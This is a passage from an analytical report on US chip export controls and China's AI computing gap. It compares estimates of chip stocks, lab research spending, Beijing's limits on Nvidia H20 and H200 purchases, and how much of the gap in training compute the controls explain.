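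The five largest American cloud and internet companies own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, about five times ChinaTalk's total for China and twelve times Epoch AI's. Google alone owns the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips.

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China's national chip total matters less than whether it can gather enough chips for one lab to match the Americans. It estimates that China could already assemble a 100,000-chip cluster, as large as xAI's. The argument is sound, because a lab's training run uses only that lab's chips. But the estimate doesn't adjust for computing power, and 1.9 million of China's 4.6 million chips are H20s and a related model. A hundred thousand H20s have the arithmetic speed of 15,000 H100s. CSIS also estimates that China has 790,000 A800s and H800s, more than three times Epoch AI's figure. If CSIS is right about those,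 Chinese labs had a much larger reserve for training than most of the estimates here assume, and the controls would have taken correspondingly longer to affect them.

### Less money, spent later

Chinese labs would have had less computing than American ones even if the United States had never restricted a chip. The best evidence is the research spending of MiniMax and Z.AI. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of each final run from its size in FLOP, the likely efficiency of an H800 and a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Their percentages imply the following split:

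| Company | Final runs | Experiments and other research |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $480 million | $4.5 billion |
| Z.AI | $27 million | $189 million |
| MiniMax | $32 million | $109 million |

OpenAI spent 15 to 18 times as much as each Chinese lab on final runs, but 24 to 41 times as much on everything else. Comparisons of published training runs therefore understate how far these labs trailed in total computing. Figures for the share of each lab's spending that went to final runs are rough. Hailuo, a family of video models, accounts for much of MiniMax's spending on final runs, and excluding it lowers the company's share from 22.6% to 12.2%, about the same as Z.AI's.

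Z.AI's $216 million was about twice its 2025 revenue of $105 million (CAISI, 2026). It could not have matched OpenAI's budget at any chip price. MiniMax rented all of its research computing and Z.AI rented most of it, so the controls affected both mainly through the computing that cloud companies could offer and the prices they charged.

Lack of money is now a weaker explanation for Z.AI's limited computing power. The company's market value rose from $7 billion when it listed in January 2026 to $65 billion by July. If its computing power does not grow in step with the money it can now raise, a chip shortage will be a much better explanation than it was in 2025.

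The large Chinese companies had more money than the start-ups, but they also spent less than their American counterparts. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, according to Kyle Chan's 2026 testimony to the US House committee on China, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Tencent budgeted a little over $10 billion for 2025, before it ran short of chips. Chan attributes the start-ups' lack of computing power to both the controls and limited capital, and does not try to separate their effects.

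The two causes are hard to separate because the controls also affect how much a company wants to spend. An executive who can buy only H20s has less reason to approve a large data centre than one who can buy Nvidia's best chips. Investors may also hesitate to back a lab that a new rule could cut off from chips. Some of the capital gap may therefore be an indirect effect of the controls.

Chinese companies also started buying late. From 2020 to 2022, when nothing stopped them from buying more, they acquired A100s equivalent to about 62,000 H100s. No company bought as many as 50,000 A100s in 2021, for example. In nine months of 2023, Chinese companies acquired H800s equivalent to about 116,000 H100s. They had little reason to hurry before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, nearly eight weeks after the first rule.

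### Beijing's limits on the H20 and H200

From the second half of 2025, the Chinese government also kept American chips out. Nvidia had thought it could sell $2–5 billion of H20s in a single quarter, but its licensed sales came to only about $60 million. At $12,000 per chip, the shortfall was about 160,000 to 410,000 chips, or 24,000 to 62,000 H100e. Beijing was not the only obstacle, but even if it caused the whole shortfall, the loss in training capacity was small, though the loss for serving users and for reinforcement learning was larger.

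The H200 matters more because it computes as fast as an H100. About 116,000 of them would have doubled China's legal stock of H800-class chips. Washington licensed small quantities from February 2026, but Beijing's approval remained uncertain. ChinaTalk's spring count excluded all pending orders because regulators had not yet approved them.

These decisions came too late to explain any gap that existed before mid-2025. They matter more for 2026, when a Chinese lab's shortage of training chips was partly due to its own government's preference that it wait for Huawei's. The American controls helped create that preference. According to Kyle Chan, the 2022 and 2023 rules pushed Chinese policymakers to prioritize self-sufficiency in chips, so a strict division of blame between Washington and Beijing would be artificial.

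### How much of the gap the controls explain

Epoch AI's trend lines give a rough upper limit on how much of the gap the controls explain. If Chinese training compute would have grown as fast as everyone else's from some date onwards without the controls, the gap would have stayed at its size on that date, and the controls would explain only the growth since. The shares in the table use logarithms because the gap is a ratio. For example, a gap of 8.4 times is 2.7 times 3.1, and the factor of 3.1 makes up 53% of it on a logarithmic scale.

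| Controls start to affect training | Gap at that date | Growth in gap to January 2025 | Share of gap from controls, at most | Equivalent lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022, with no delay | 2.7 times | 3.1 times | 53% | 5.2 months |
| October 2023, a year after the first rule | 4.5 times | 1.9 times | 30% | 2.9 months |
| October 2024, a year after the H800 ban | 7.4 times | 1.1 times | 6% | 0.6 months |

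The first row is implausible because labs kept their chips and could buy H800s for another year. The second row applies Grunewald's shortest delay to the first rule, and the third applies it to the H800 ban. On this evidence, the controls explain less than a third of the gap in training compute at the start of 2025, and possibly almost none. The gap was already widening before the first rule, so the true share may be well below these limits. The share could be higher only if Chinese labs would have increased their training compute faster than the rest of the world without the controls, as well-funded labs that are catching up might.

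The share of the gap due to the controls has probably risen since January 2025. Tencent left money unspent, Alibaba rationed computing among its teams, and the United States stopped H20 exports. A second rough calculation estimates how much computing the rules might have kept from China in total. Chinese companies spent about $18 billion on 1.5 million H20s, which gave them 224,000 H100e. At $30,000 each, the same money would have bought about 600,000 H100s. The companies also had at least $11 billion of H20 orders outstanding when the licence requirement arrived, enough to buy about another 370,000 H100s. Spending both sums on H100s instead would have added a net 750,000 H100e or so, raising China's total from 2.8 million to 3.6 million, or from 14% to 18% of the world's computing.

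That would have been a large gain for training, more than three times the legal stock of A100s, A800s and H800s, but it would still have left all of China with less computing power than Google. The estimate could be too high, because companies with access to H100s would have bought fewer Ascends and fewer smuggled chips, or too low, because they would probably have spent more from mid-2025 onwards.

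No clean comparison can show how much of the gap the controls explain, because the rules covered every Chinese lab at once and left no unrestricted group to compare them with. The rules also came just weeks before ChatGPT changed what every company wanted to buy. Their effect is also hard to separate from that of earlier controls. AI Frontiers argues that if the Dutch government had not blocked the sale of an extreme ultraviolet machine to SMIC in 2019, SMIC could have become the second-largest maker of advanced AI chips. The 2022 chip rules would then have done much less damage, so part of their effect is attributable to the 2019 decision.

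Companies outside China that also trail the leaders offer an imperfect comparison. Mistral, a French lab that could buy any Nvidia chip, released Mistral Medium 3 in May 2025 with an ECI score of 134.9, while DeepSeek's R1 update that month scored 141.8. Amazon, which has ample money and makes its own AI chips, released the best American open model in December 2026. By Raschka's count, it was 175 days behind the leaders at launch, nearly three times as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Mistral had much less money than the leading labs, and Amazon may have kept better models private. But neither faced chip controls, and both trailed further than the best Chinese labs, so a lag of several months does not by itself show that a lab is short of chips.
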